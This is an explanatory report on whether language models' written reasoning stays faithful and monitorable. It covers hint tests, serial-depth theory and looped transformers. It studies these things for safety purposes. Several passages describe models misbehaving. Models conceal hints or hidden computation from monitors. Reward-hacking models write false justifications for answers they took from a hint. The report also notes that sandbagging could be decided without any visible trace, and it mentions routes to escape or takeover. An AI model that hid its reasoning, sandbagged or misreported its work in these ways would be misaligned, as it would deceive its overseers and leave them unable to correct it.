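# Chain-of-thought reasoning under verification: whether written reasoning stays faithful, useful and readable

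## Written reasoning in language models and what can be asked of it

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. It may be two lines of arithmetic for a small sum or many pages for a hard programming task. Most of the leading models now write one before they answer. Developers want the trace because it improves answers, users want to follow the solution, and safety teams search it for signs that a model is about to misbehave. These uses rely on different properties of the text, and a trace can have one while lacking another.

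### How a model comes to write out its reasoning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in all the text so far and produces one more token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again, building the answer one token at a time.

In one forward pass, computation moves from early layers to late ones, and the number of layers in a standard model is fixed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, points out that during a long calculation, a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only as a written token. The text therefore works as a kind of memory, where the model writes down partial results that later passes use to continue the calculation.

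Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, gives the example of a model asked for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model first writes down 5 and 5, which have the right sum but a product of 25. It then tries 3 and 7 and finds that both conditions hold. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning as this kind of search, in which the results of earlier steps determine what to try next and when to stop. A single forward pass has little room for such a search because its length is fixed before the question arrives, whereas a trace can be as long as the problem requires.

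Before models wrote traces unasked, researchers found, mostly in 2022, that a model solved more problems if the prompt told it to think step by step or showed it a few worked solutions. Korbak and colleagues credit this finding to Reynolds and McDonell (2021), Kojima and colleagues (2022) and Wei and colleagues (2022). A trace elicited by a prompt is ordinary model output, which developers train to look helpful and harmless. The trace comes under the same pressure, which is one reason to be wary of it as evidence.

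Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 (2024) was an early example, write traces because of how developers train them. Developers use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks the final answers, and training makes whatever preceded a correct answer more likely. In the pure form of this method, nobody marks the trace. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace to the network's internal activations, because training shapes both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. A trace can therefore contain things that a developer would have penalised in the answer, such as a plan to cheat.

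A model's written reasoning looks much like scratch work. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, Claude restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops what fails. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a similar guide, says the reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute's *Reasoning*, part of the manual for its model-testing software, warns that GPT-5.6 models may produce no reasoning tokens on an easy prompt, even at a high effort setting. Users cannot switch off reasoning in some other models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

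### Four properties and one jacket

A jacket costs 80. A shop takes 25% off, then another 10% off the reduced price. The first discount lowers the price to 60, and the second lowers it to 54. This trivial problem is enough to distinguish four things that people tend to confuse when they call machine reasoning "good".

A trace is *needed* when the model could not have reached the answer without writing it. Whether a trace is needed depends on both the model and the task, and nobody can determine this by reading the text. Korbak and colleagues make the same distinction between the necessity of thinking out loud and the propensity to do so.

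A trace is *faithful* when it accurately describes what produced the answer. This requires both disclosure, meaning that the factors that influenced the answer appear in the trace, and dependence, meaning that changing the relevant written steps would change the answer. Nwadike and colleagues use the word in much the same sense, for a trace that reflects the intermediate information the model relied on.

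A trace is *valid* when each step follows from the question and the steps before it. A checker can judge this from the text alone, without knowing how the model works inside or what else was in its prompt. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic, wherever the subject allows them, and treat a judge's opinion that the steps look plausible as weaker evidence.

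A trace is *legible* to a given reader, whether a person or a machine, if that reader can follow it. Readers can differ in which traces they are able to follow.

Suppose a small model gets the jacket problem right only if it writes something down or finds the answer somewhere. It might produce any of these traces, which all end in 54.

- The sound trace: "25% of 80 is 20, which leaves 60. 10% of 60 is 6, which leaves 54."
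- The backfilled trace: exactly the same words. This time, though, an answer key had leaked into the prompt. The model took 54 from the key and wrote the steps afterwards to fit.
- The lucky trace: "25% and 10% make 35%. 35% of 80 is 26. 80 minus 26 is 54."
- The shorthand trace: "K vel M ti 54", where K and M stand for 80 and 60, "vel" for taking off a quarter and "ti" for taking off a tenth. Nobody has given the reader this code.

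| Trace | Needed | Faithful | Valid | Legible to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Backfilled | no | no | yes | yes |
| Lucky | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Shorthand | yes | yes | yes | no |

The lucky trace contains two mistakes that cancel. It adds successive discounts of 25% and 10% to get 35%, when together they take 32.5% off the original price. It then calculates 35% of 80 as 26 instead of 28. The first mistake makes the discount 2 too large and the second makes it 2 too small, so the final price of 54 is correct. Though the reasoning is bad, the trace accurately records how the model got to 54. If the 26 is corrected to 28 and the rest is left alone, the model will go on to answer 52.

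The backfilled trace is the opposite case. If the 60 in the sound trace is changed to 70, a model that relies on its written steps will take a tenth off 70 and answer 63. If the same change is made to the backfilled trace, the answer stays at 54, because it came from the key. The backfilled trace also fails on disclosure, though adding one sentence that acknowledged the key would fix that without changing the arithmetic. Nothing in the wording shows that the model used the key. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, likens reasoning traces to what a tutor might say while helping a student, and a tutor's explanation sounds the same whether or not the tutor looked up the answer first.

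The needed and faithful columns agree in every row of the table because the example assumes a weak model. A stronger model that can work out the price in one forward pass may still write the sound trace and take its answer from the last line, which makes the trace faithful but unneeded. A trace that is needed but unfaithful is more worrying. On a hard problem, a model may need its trace to carry intermediate results yet leave out something else that influenced the answer. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even when a task forces some of the reasoning into the text, the incriminating part may stay hidden in the activations.

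The usual training signal reflects little of this, because a program that checks only the final answer gives all four traces full marks.

Safety researchers also ask whether a model is *monitorable*, meaning that a monitor can detect the behaviour it is looking for from the model's trace, its actions or both. A trace can fall short on one of the four properties and still help a monitor do this. If the lucky trace had opened with "let's find the answer key", a monitor looking for cheating could have detected it despite any errors in the percentages.

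### Raw traces and summaries

Only people with access to a trace can ask any of these questions about it. For the leading commercial models, that usually means the developer and hardly anyone else.

OpenAI withheld the raw reasoning of o1 from the start. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison objected that this hid key details of how the model handled his prompts. One of OpenAI's reasons was competitive advantage, which he took to mean keeping rivals from training their own models on the traces. The practice has since become normal. OpenAI gives developers who use models such as GPT-5.5 a summary on request, but never the raw tokens. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models.

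Anthropic does much the same with Claude. No setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes a summary, which older Claude models return by default and newer ones return only if the developer asks for it. The developer still pays for the full reasoning and receives an encrypted copy to send back in the next turn of the conversation. On several models, requests that try to get Claude to reproduce its reasoning in the answer may be refused.

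By contrast, people who run a downloadable model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss themselves get the raw trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises against showing that trace to the users of a chat service, since it may contain harmful material or repeat the developer's private instructions. OpenAI recommends a summary here too, with the summarising model filtering out harmful material.

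The companies do read the raw text, mostly using other programs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, reports that the company's internal monitoring covers everything the model does on a task, including its chains of thought. A few outsiders get access by agreement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, worked with the raw traces of GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published report. METR says that their review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that rested on non-public information.

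A summary is poor material for testing the properties above because it is a separate text with a different author. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, which may be enough for a user who wants the gist. But a summariser could make the shorthand trace seem legible by turning it into fluent English. It could reduce the lucky trace to "applied both discounts and got 54", omitting both mistakes. If a summary doesn't mention a leaked key, the summariser may have left it out. Evidence about whether traces are faithful therefore has to come from the developers, from the few outsiders with special access, or from models whose raw output is open to anyone.

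### Three ways of becoming more like a computer

Developers are trying to make this loose, conversational reasoning behave more like a computation. That can mean at least three different changes, some of which conflict.

Sometimes it means that something checks the steps. A *verifier* is anything that accepts or rejects a step or a whole solution, such as another model, a set of tests, a logic solver or a proof checker. In the jacket example, a verifier would recompute 25% of 80 and 10% of 60 and compare the results with what the model wrote. Nwadike and colleagues point to PRM800K, a large collection of judgements on whether individual steps in mathematics solutions are correct. Researchers can use it to measure validity and to train models for it.

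Sometimes the model writes its steps in code or formal logic, and a separate program runs them. For a price of 80 with discounts of 25% and then 10%, the model writes `80 * 0.75 * 0.90`, and an interpreter returns 54. The interpreter does the multiplication, but the model still has to translate the question correctly. If it added the discounts together, it would write `80 * 0.65`, and the interpreter would correctly compute that as 52, which is the wrong answer to the question.

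And sometimes it means moving computation into internal loops. In a looped model, the intermediate results go through the same layers more than once before the next token appears. Raschka describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that sends them through its 22 blocks of layers twice. The extra computation produces no text. With enough of it, a model might answer the jacket question with "54" and nothing else. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra uses a technique of this kind, and that as a result part of its reasoning is no longer in natural language. Raschka thinks Astra is probably looped, though OpenAI has not confirmed it. He doubts that looping obscures the trace much, since a looped model can still write one.

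Checking gives a person a verdict on a step to inspect, and outside execution gives them a program and its output. Internal loops remove steps that the model might otherwise have had to write down. The argument that "more computer-like" reasoning is welcome because computers are exact and open to audit therefore applies to verifiers and interpreters, but not to internal loops.

Even verifiers and interpreters need to be careful, because correct steps don't show that a model can be trusted. A perfect checker of arithmetic and logic, given the four jacket traces, would pass the backfilled trace, which is word for word the same as the sound one. It would reject the lucky trace, although that trace accurately records what the model did. Passing the backfilled trace does establish that 54 is the right price, which is all a shopper needs. But it gives almost no information about how the same model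 will do without a leaked key.

Researchers disagree about how much this gap matters. Amii's explainer concludes that nobody should use chains of thought to ensure safety, or even rely on them to debug a model's performance. Korbak and colleagues consider reading them an imperfect and fragile safeguard, but one worth keeping alongside others. Nwadike and colleagues treat imperfect faithfulness as a research problem to measure and improve, not a reason to give up on traces. They disagree partly because they require different things of the text. Amii wants it to reflect the model's computation faithfully, while Korbak and colleagues ask only that a monitor reading it catch some misbehaviour it would otherwise have missed.

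We can ask whether a model's answer depends on its written steps, whether those steps accurately describe how the model produced the answer, and whether checking them makes the answer or the description more reliable. We can also ask how much harder the reasoning becomes for people to read with each gain in reliability.

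## When a model needs its written steps

Before it has to write something down, a model can work out only what fits into a single forward pass. Theoretical results bound this amount, and tests on current models show how much of that capacity they have learned to use. Both matter for safety because reasoning that fits into one pass leaves no text to read.

### Twenty pointers

Imagine a table of 100 numbered lines, each holding the number of another line. Line 7 holds 52, line 52 holds 31, line 31 holds 88, and so on. The task is to start at line 7, follow 20 pointers and report the last number. Each lookup needs the result of the one before.

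Suppose a model has the table in its prompt and must answer immediately. Within a forward pass, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. If the network has 24 layers and each lookup takes two, the model can follow only 12 pointers before it must produce a token, so it has to guess the twentieth number.

With a trace, the model writes 52, and the software feeds that token back to the first layer. The next pass starts from 52, can use all 24 layers again, and produces 31. Twenty passes are enough even if each makes only one lookup. In general, a network of L layers does about L serial steps per pass, so writing T tokens allows up to about L × T steps. Here that is 480 steps, of which the lookups use 40.

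A longer prompt does not add this kind of depth. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that more text makes the computation wider, because the network processes more positions in parallel. Information still passes through at most L layers before the network produces a token.

### What the theory establishes

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much different amounts of writing add to what a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve. The amounts depend on n, the length of the input.

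| Written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more at best |
| About n | Simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and switches between a fixed number of states |
| About n² | Decide whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

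The claim that a transformer cannot do the later tasks without writing rests on standard conjectures in complexity theory. For the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that carries out one step of a Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, with each token it writes. The design uses an idealised version of attention, the operation that lets one position in the text draw information from others. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

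He and colleagues start from a trained model and ask what it can do without the content of its trace. They define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it, where a shallow circuit is one whose depth doesn't depend on the length of the input. Suppose we replace the trace with text that doesn't depend on it, such as a row of dots or a restatement of the question. Producing that text and then answering takes a fixed number of passes, which together form a shallow circuit. The model's accuracy therefore cannot exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

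One experiment used a task that resembles combining shuffles of five cards. The input is a series of shuffles from a set of 60, and the answer is the single shuffle that has the same overall effect. If a standard conjecture holds, shallow circuits can do no better than guess once the series is long. Small networks that learned to write the running result after each shuffle solved every length tested, from 8 shuffles to 128. Erasing those written results reduced accuracy to chance. Networks that learned to answer without writing solved short series, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones. Networks with more layers could handle longer series before this drop.

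Larger reasoning models also lost accuracy without their traces. On two sets of math problems, MATH-500 and AIME, open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost between 52 and 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than the shuffling result that traces are necessary, because nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach on these problems without one. A model that normally writes a trace may do badly without it, even on a problem that another model could solve without one.

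The theorem also does not give the length at which a particular network no longer has enough depth. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) try to quantify this in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of simple operations a model can perform between one readable point and the next. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding four numbers, for instance, has depth two, because a model can sum two pairs at the same time and then add the results.

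For Google's Gemma 3 models, with tokens as the readable points, the calculated upper bounds on depth are 4,490 for the smallest version and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the largest model's bound. These figures describe what the architecture permits, and a trained model may use far less depth.

### Why meaningless text can help

He and colleagues cite Pfau and colleagues (2024) and Goyal and colleagues (2024) for the finding that filler or pause tokens, which carry no information, can reproduce some of the gains from a chain of thought. This seems to contradict the idea that models benefit from writing down intermediate results.

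The pointer table shows how both can be true. If 100 meaningless tokens follow the table, the network can use each one to keep track of a different line. In the first round of lookups, it finds where every line points. In the next four rounds, it finds where every line leads after two, four, eight and sixteen hops. A sixth round combines four hops with sixteen to make twenty. At two layers a round, this takes 12 of the network's 24 layers. The filler tokens supply no intermediate results, but they give the network places to do many lookups at once. A large enough table and a long enough chain would still require more layers than the network has.

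GPT-6 Astra benefits from filler tokens on some tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) appended the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to questions that the model had to answer without written reasoning. On competition mathematics, the model scored 77.1% with no filler. A hundred counting tokens added 9.5 points and 500 added 12.4, but 1,000 brought no further gain. On a test of numerical questions about scheming, ten filler tokens lowered the score by about 14 points.

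So when a model does better with a long trace than with none, part of the gain may come from the extra positions rather than the words. By the theorem, filler can help a model approach the ceiling of a task, but any accuracy above that ceiling has to come from what the trace contains.

### The argument from necessity

Safety researchers argue from this limit that if a harmful task needs more serial steps than one pass can provide, some of a standard transformer's reasoning must pass through the text, where a monitor can look for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit the argument to Korbak and colleagues. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) state the practical claim in their paper's title, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

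The argument is appealing because developers and monitors do not have to assume that the model describes itself honestly. Even a model instructed to conceal its path through the pointer table would have to write down some of the line numbers to succeed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this idea. The company gave models a programming task and a secret mathematics problem, and told them to hide the numerical answer in their code without alerting a monitor. It chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve these problems alongside the programming task, but a monitor that saw both its trace and its actions caught it every time. GPT-5.6 Sol almost completely failed some problems that it could usually solve when it did not have to hide its work. The result supports the argument, but the conditions favoured the monitor because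 OpenAI had picked problems that needed a trace and had told the monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics.

One weakness of the argument is that a model may need to write down only a small part of its reasoning. The 24-layer network can make 12 lookups in a pass, so to follow 20 pointers it has to write down only the twelfth number and then the answer, without the other 18 intermediate results. It does not have to explain why it is following the pointers. As He and colleagues point out, their theorems do not require a trace to be faithful or readable by people.

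A model's need for its written steps doesn't make them readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect people to understand a model's tokens because the model learned to use them by imitating human text. Training that rewards only correct answers can reinforce different uses. They think reasoning training has so far shaped traces less than that early imitation did, but that much more of it could change this. A trace the model needs could then look like the shorthand version of the jacket calculation.

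Some harmful decisions also take very few steps of reasoning. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), guesses that simple sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, takes between zero and three steps of inference. He expects that a model would need many more to copy itself out of its developer's control or to take over. If he is right, a model could decide to sandbag within one forward pass and then write thousands of tokens of ordinary work. The argument from necessity applies more to long plans than to decisions like this one.

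The other weakness is that fewer tasks will require written reasoning if each new generation of models solves more problems in a single pass.

### How much models can do without writing

Researchers measure this no-CoT capability by requiring the model to answer immediately. A *no-CoT time horizon* expresses the result as human working time. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical entrant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, would need for each of a set of mathematics problems. He then found the estimated time at which a model gets half of the problems right without a trace.

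According to the system card, the UK AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without writing out its reasoning, Astra solves about half of the problems that would take a person roughly half an hour. This does not mean that it can do any half-hour task without writing, or that its forward pass contains the equivalent of half an hour of human thought. A person may spend most of that time on false starts or slow arithmetic. The institute also warns that the figure may be inflated, because some of the problems could have been in Astra's training data.

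*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of 37 tests, including puzzles, code and science questions, and arrived at a similar figure. That figure is much less certain because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, which left too few hard tasks to show where it begins to fail. A curve fitted to the short-answer tests alone put the horizon at 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary tests, with tasks that take a person from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Overall, they judge the horizon to be between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

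A reader objected that nothing in the data justified the zeros. The researchers replied that Astra does badly even on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail on much longer ones. Its scores vary widely between kinds of task. Without a trace, it solved 77% of the competition mathematics problems but only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, another number grid. The chosen success rate matters just as much. With the imaginary tests included, the same curve gives a horizon of about 19 minutes at a 50% success rate and only 1.5 minutes at 80%. A single horizon is therefore a rough way to compare models and a poor guide to whether a particular task needs a trace.

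The jump itself is harder to explain away. The same suite includes chains of lookups, much like the pointer table, and Astra followed chains of up to ten hops without an error, where GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. Subramani wrote new questions, which Astra could not have memorised, and ran 24 of them at least 20 times each with no reasoning tokens. One asked the model to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra's accuracy dropped to 70% and Sol's to zero. Replacing the river's name with a clue about Einstein's birthplace lowered Astra's accuracy to 20%.

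Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol's at two or three. He thinks a person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions Astra gets wrong. His test is small and informal, but it makes contamination an unlikely explanation for the whole improvement.

### Looped transformers

Looped transformers can fit more reasoning into a pass by reusing their layers, which makes the pass deeper. A conventional transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, sends that list through its layers once, and converts the result into the next token. A looped transformer sends the list from the last layer back to the first for another run before converting it. Engineers also call this recurrent depth.

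Raschka explains that Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 blocks twice with the same weights, starting the second run from the first run's results. The model stores only 22 blocks, which saves memory, but does about as much computation as one with 44 separate blocks. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 blocks four times, for a total of 192.

Loops add processing without adding much knowledge. Raschka describes experiments from 2025 in which looping barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems. In the pointer example, running the 24 layers twice allows 24 lookups in a pass, so the model can follow all 20 pointers without writing down any intermediate numbers.

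Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) builds on the measure from Brown-Cohen and colleagues to compare such designs. The depth of a looped transformer is the depth of one loop times the number of loops, so a 60-layer model that loops twice has about the same depth as a conventional 120-layer model. Depth grows far more in models that pass their internal state, instead of a token, from one step of reasoning to the next, because the depth of a single pass is multiplied by the number of unwritten steps, which could run to thousands.

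In a statement quoted by Raschka, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He meant this to reassure, but Redwood Research argues that even a doubling through loops would equal years of growth in conventional models. Depth alone probably doesn't explain Astra's results, because doubling it would not turn 3.6 minutes into 30.9. A model can also learn to use the same layers more efficiently, as the shortcut through the pointer table shows. Subramani suspects that loops also help by giving the model a second chance to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. Outsiders can't settle this while OpenAI keeps the architecture private, and they also disagree about why Astra is harder to monitor.

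Some safety researchers worry that models may use looping, also called recurrent depth, because investigators have relied on reading chains of thought. An expert quoted by Fortune called OpenAI's reported use of the technique "potentially reckless". He said that reading chains of thought had been one of the few ways to reconstruct how several OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

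In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (October 2026) prove that a looped transformer with L loops can carry out a general computation with a trace L times shorter, because it does the work of L written steps before each token. In the pointer task, a model with five loops might write down only every fifth line number. The length of a trace would then be a poor measure of how much serial computation the model did.

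This result shows only what is possible, and Zhou and Lu ran no experiments. Their design also assumes that the right intermediate values are in the model's memory when it starts. They suspect that such a scheme would be hard for real models to learn, because ordinary next-token training gives no direct feedback on the intermediate steps.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran two small versions of Ouro with the default four loops, then with six and eight. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it contained a condition Ouro was supposed to take into account. A second model judged whether the trace acknowledged using this information. Some prompts also told Ouro to conceal the information or warned that a monitor was watching for it.

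The score allows for correct answers a model could have reached without the hint. If a model gets 40% of answers right without the hint and 80% with it, the hint must account for at least half of its successes, so a monitor should flag at least half of them. A score of 100% means the monitor reached that minimum.

More loops lowered the score on three of the eight tasks, and only when the prompt called for concealment. With direct instructions to conceal, the smaller Ouro model's score fell from 77.9% at four loops to 41.8% at eight on logic problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science, and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks did not decline consistently. Changes in accuracy and trace length did not explain the drops. On one logic puzzle, the trace mentioned the user's guess 22 times with four loops, six times with six loops, and never with eight, though the final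 answer stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B with six conventional models of similar size or depth. When told to conceal the hint, Nanbeige averaged 78.75%, while the others ranged from 66.22% to 79.25%. Without that instruction, Nanbeige scored higher than all six. These results don't suggest that looped models as a class are harder to monitor, but the models differ in training as well as architecture, so this comparison is less informative than the one within Ouro.

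Neither comparison directly tests the argument from necessity. Copying an answer from the prompt takes almost no serial reasoning, so even a model with no loops could do it without writing anything. Wang and colleagues measured whether the trace mentions the hint's influence, and a model can leave that out no matter how much of its other reasoning it has to write down.

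## Whether a trace mentions what influenced the answer

A trace can contain every step of a calculation but fail to disclose that the model took the answer from a note in its prompt. To test for disclosure, researchers have to know what influenced the answer. They can rarely work this out from a model's internals, so they usually plant an influence themselves.

### The hint test

The standard test has four steps:

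1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours A.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the hint.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions with four options each. When researchers add the hints, the model changes 60 answers to the hinted option, and the traces for 15 of those answers mention the hint. The disclosure rate is 15/60, or 25%. The other 140 traces don't count because their answers did not change to the hinted option.

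Some of the 60 answers might have changed to the hinted option without the hint, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. We can estimate how many from the switches to the other two options available for each question. If 20 answers moved to those options, about 10 each, then chance probably accounts for about 10 of the moves to the hinted option. That leaves about 50 switches due to the hint, so the corrected rate is 15/50, or about 30%.

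This correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication that an automated research system at Redwood Research ran under human direction, points out that the assumption fails when the hint is correct. A correct hint can change the answer only if the model first got the question wrong, and a model that retries such a question often gets it right without a hint. If 25 of the 60 answers would have moved to the correct option anyway, only 35 switches are due to the hint, and the rate is 15/35, or 43%. Tests that use only wrong hints largely avoid this problem.

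The test also doesn't assess most of the answers. Meek and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases. Many models failed to mention the cue in these cases too. These omissions are hard to interpret because a model that ignored the cue had no influence to disclose, while one that considered and rejected it left out part of its reasoning.

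### From early models to reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, before developers released reasoning models. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the right answers in worked examples. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations did not mention it. The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if prompts differ only in the biasing feature and lead to different answers, but none of the traces mentions that feature, then something besides the written reasoning must affect the answer.

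Reasoning models at first seemed much more likely to mention what influenced their answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that when a cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

A few months later Chen and colleagues (2025), a team at Anthropic, published less encouraging results for R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used six kinds of hint:

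- a user's suggestion
- an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier
- a black square beside the hinted option, after worked examples in which the square marked the right answer
- invented metadata containing the answer
- grading code that seemed to have leaked into the prompt
- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

Averaged over all six types of hint, Claude mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

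The traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The team also trained an early version of Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its trace would disclose more in it. Disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

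In a further experiment, the team trained models in settings where the wrong, hinted answer earned the reward. This is a simple form of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The models learned to pick the hinted answer on more than 99% of prompts, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. On one medical question, the model had to choose which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and a hint pointed wrongly to fish. The model wrote a long argument for fish and never mentioned the hint.

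The reward-hacking result is the most troubling of these, because the models learned to exploit the reward in training and wrote false justifications for doing so. But the reward depended only on the answer, so training did not reward the models for disclosing the exploit.

### Hints that take no reasoning to use

A model can copy a hinted answer letter from the prompt without writing anything down. METR therefore tested models on questions they could answer only by using a clue. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that when a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using it.

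If a prompt says "the answer is A", a model can use the hint without mentioning it. But if the prompt says that the answer is the remainder when a long product is divided by 4, a model that can do little reasoning without a chain of thought has to do the arithmetic in its trace, which shows that it used the hint. Anthropic acknowledges in its account of the study that the questions were not hard enough to require a trace, and that a model might be unable to avoid mentioning its true reasoning on harder ones.

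Given this objection, a model that discloses a professor's suggestion only 25% of the time could still be unable to hide a complicated plan. METR also set a different standard, which is whether a monitor can tell from the trace that a model used a clue, even if the model doesn't say so.

Simple influences still matter, because a user's opinion, a leaked answer or a racial cue in a job application can distort a decision without requiring any reasoning. As models get better at solving problems without a chain of thought, they can also use more clues without writing about them.

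### Differences between models and between hints

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA and the same six types of hint. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a text hint moved the answer to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

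Size did not explain the differences. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 56.3% and 81.0%. In the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the newer model disclosed more than the older one. Young concludes from this that training matters more than scale, which is plausible, but the models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the cause.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged unauthorised access to the answer in 79.4% of the cases where it had influenced them, but acknowledged their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. Young's untested explanation is that safety training may encourage models to flag rule-breaking, while admitting deference to an expert or an earlier answer may conflict with training to reason independently.

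Young also compared the traces with the final answers that users see. A keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but final answers are normally short replies to the question, and they can leave things out for many reasons. Either way, someone who reads only the final answers will miss most of the mentions in the traces.

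Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on whether the hint is correct. Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of helpful hints. R1 rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, which shows that these hints did affect what it wrote.

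*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* found that all thirty models it covered, including recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of that gap came from questions the models could get right on a second try. Dropping every question that a model ever solved unaided removed about 41% of the correct-hint data and reduced the gap to 19 points.

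One possible reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has a disagreement to discuss that a correct hint wouldn't create. If so, the hint test may overestimate how often models mention leaked answer keys, which are usually correct. In the backfilled jacket trace, the key gave the right price, and the steps contained no error that would have prompted the model to mention the key.

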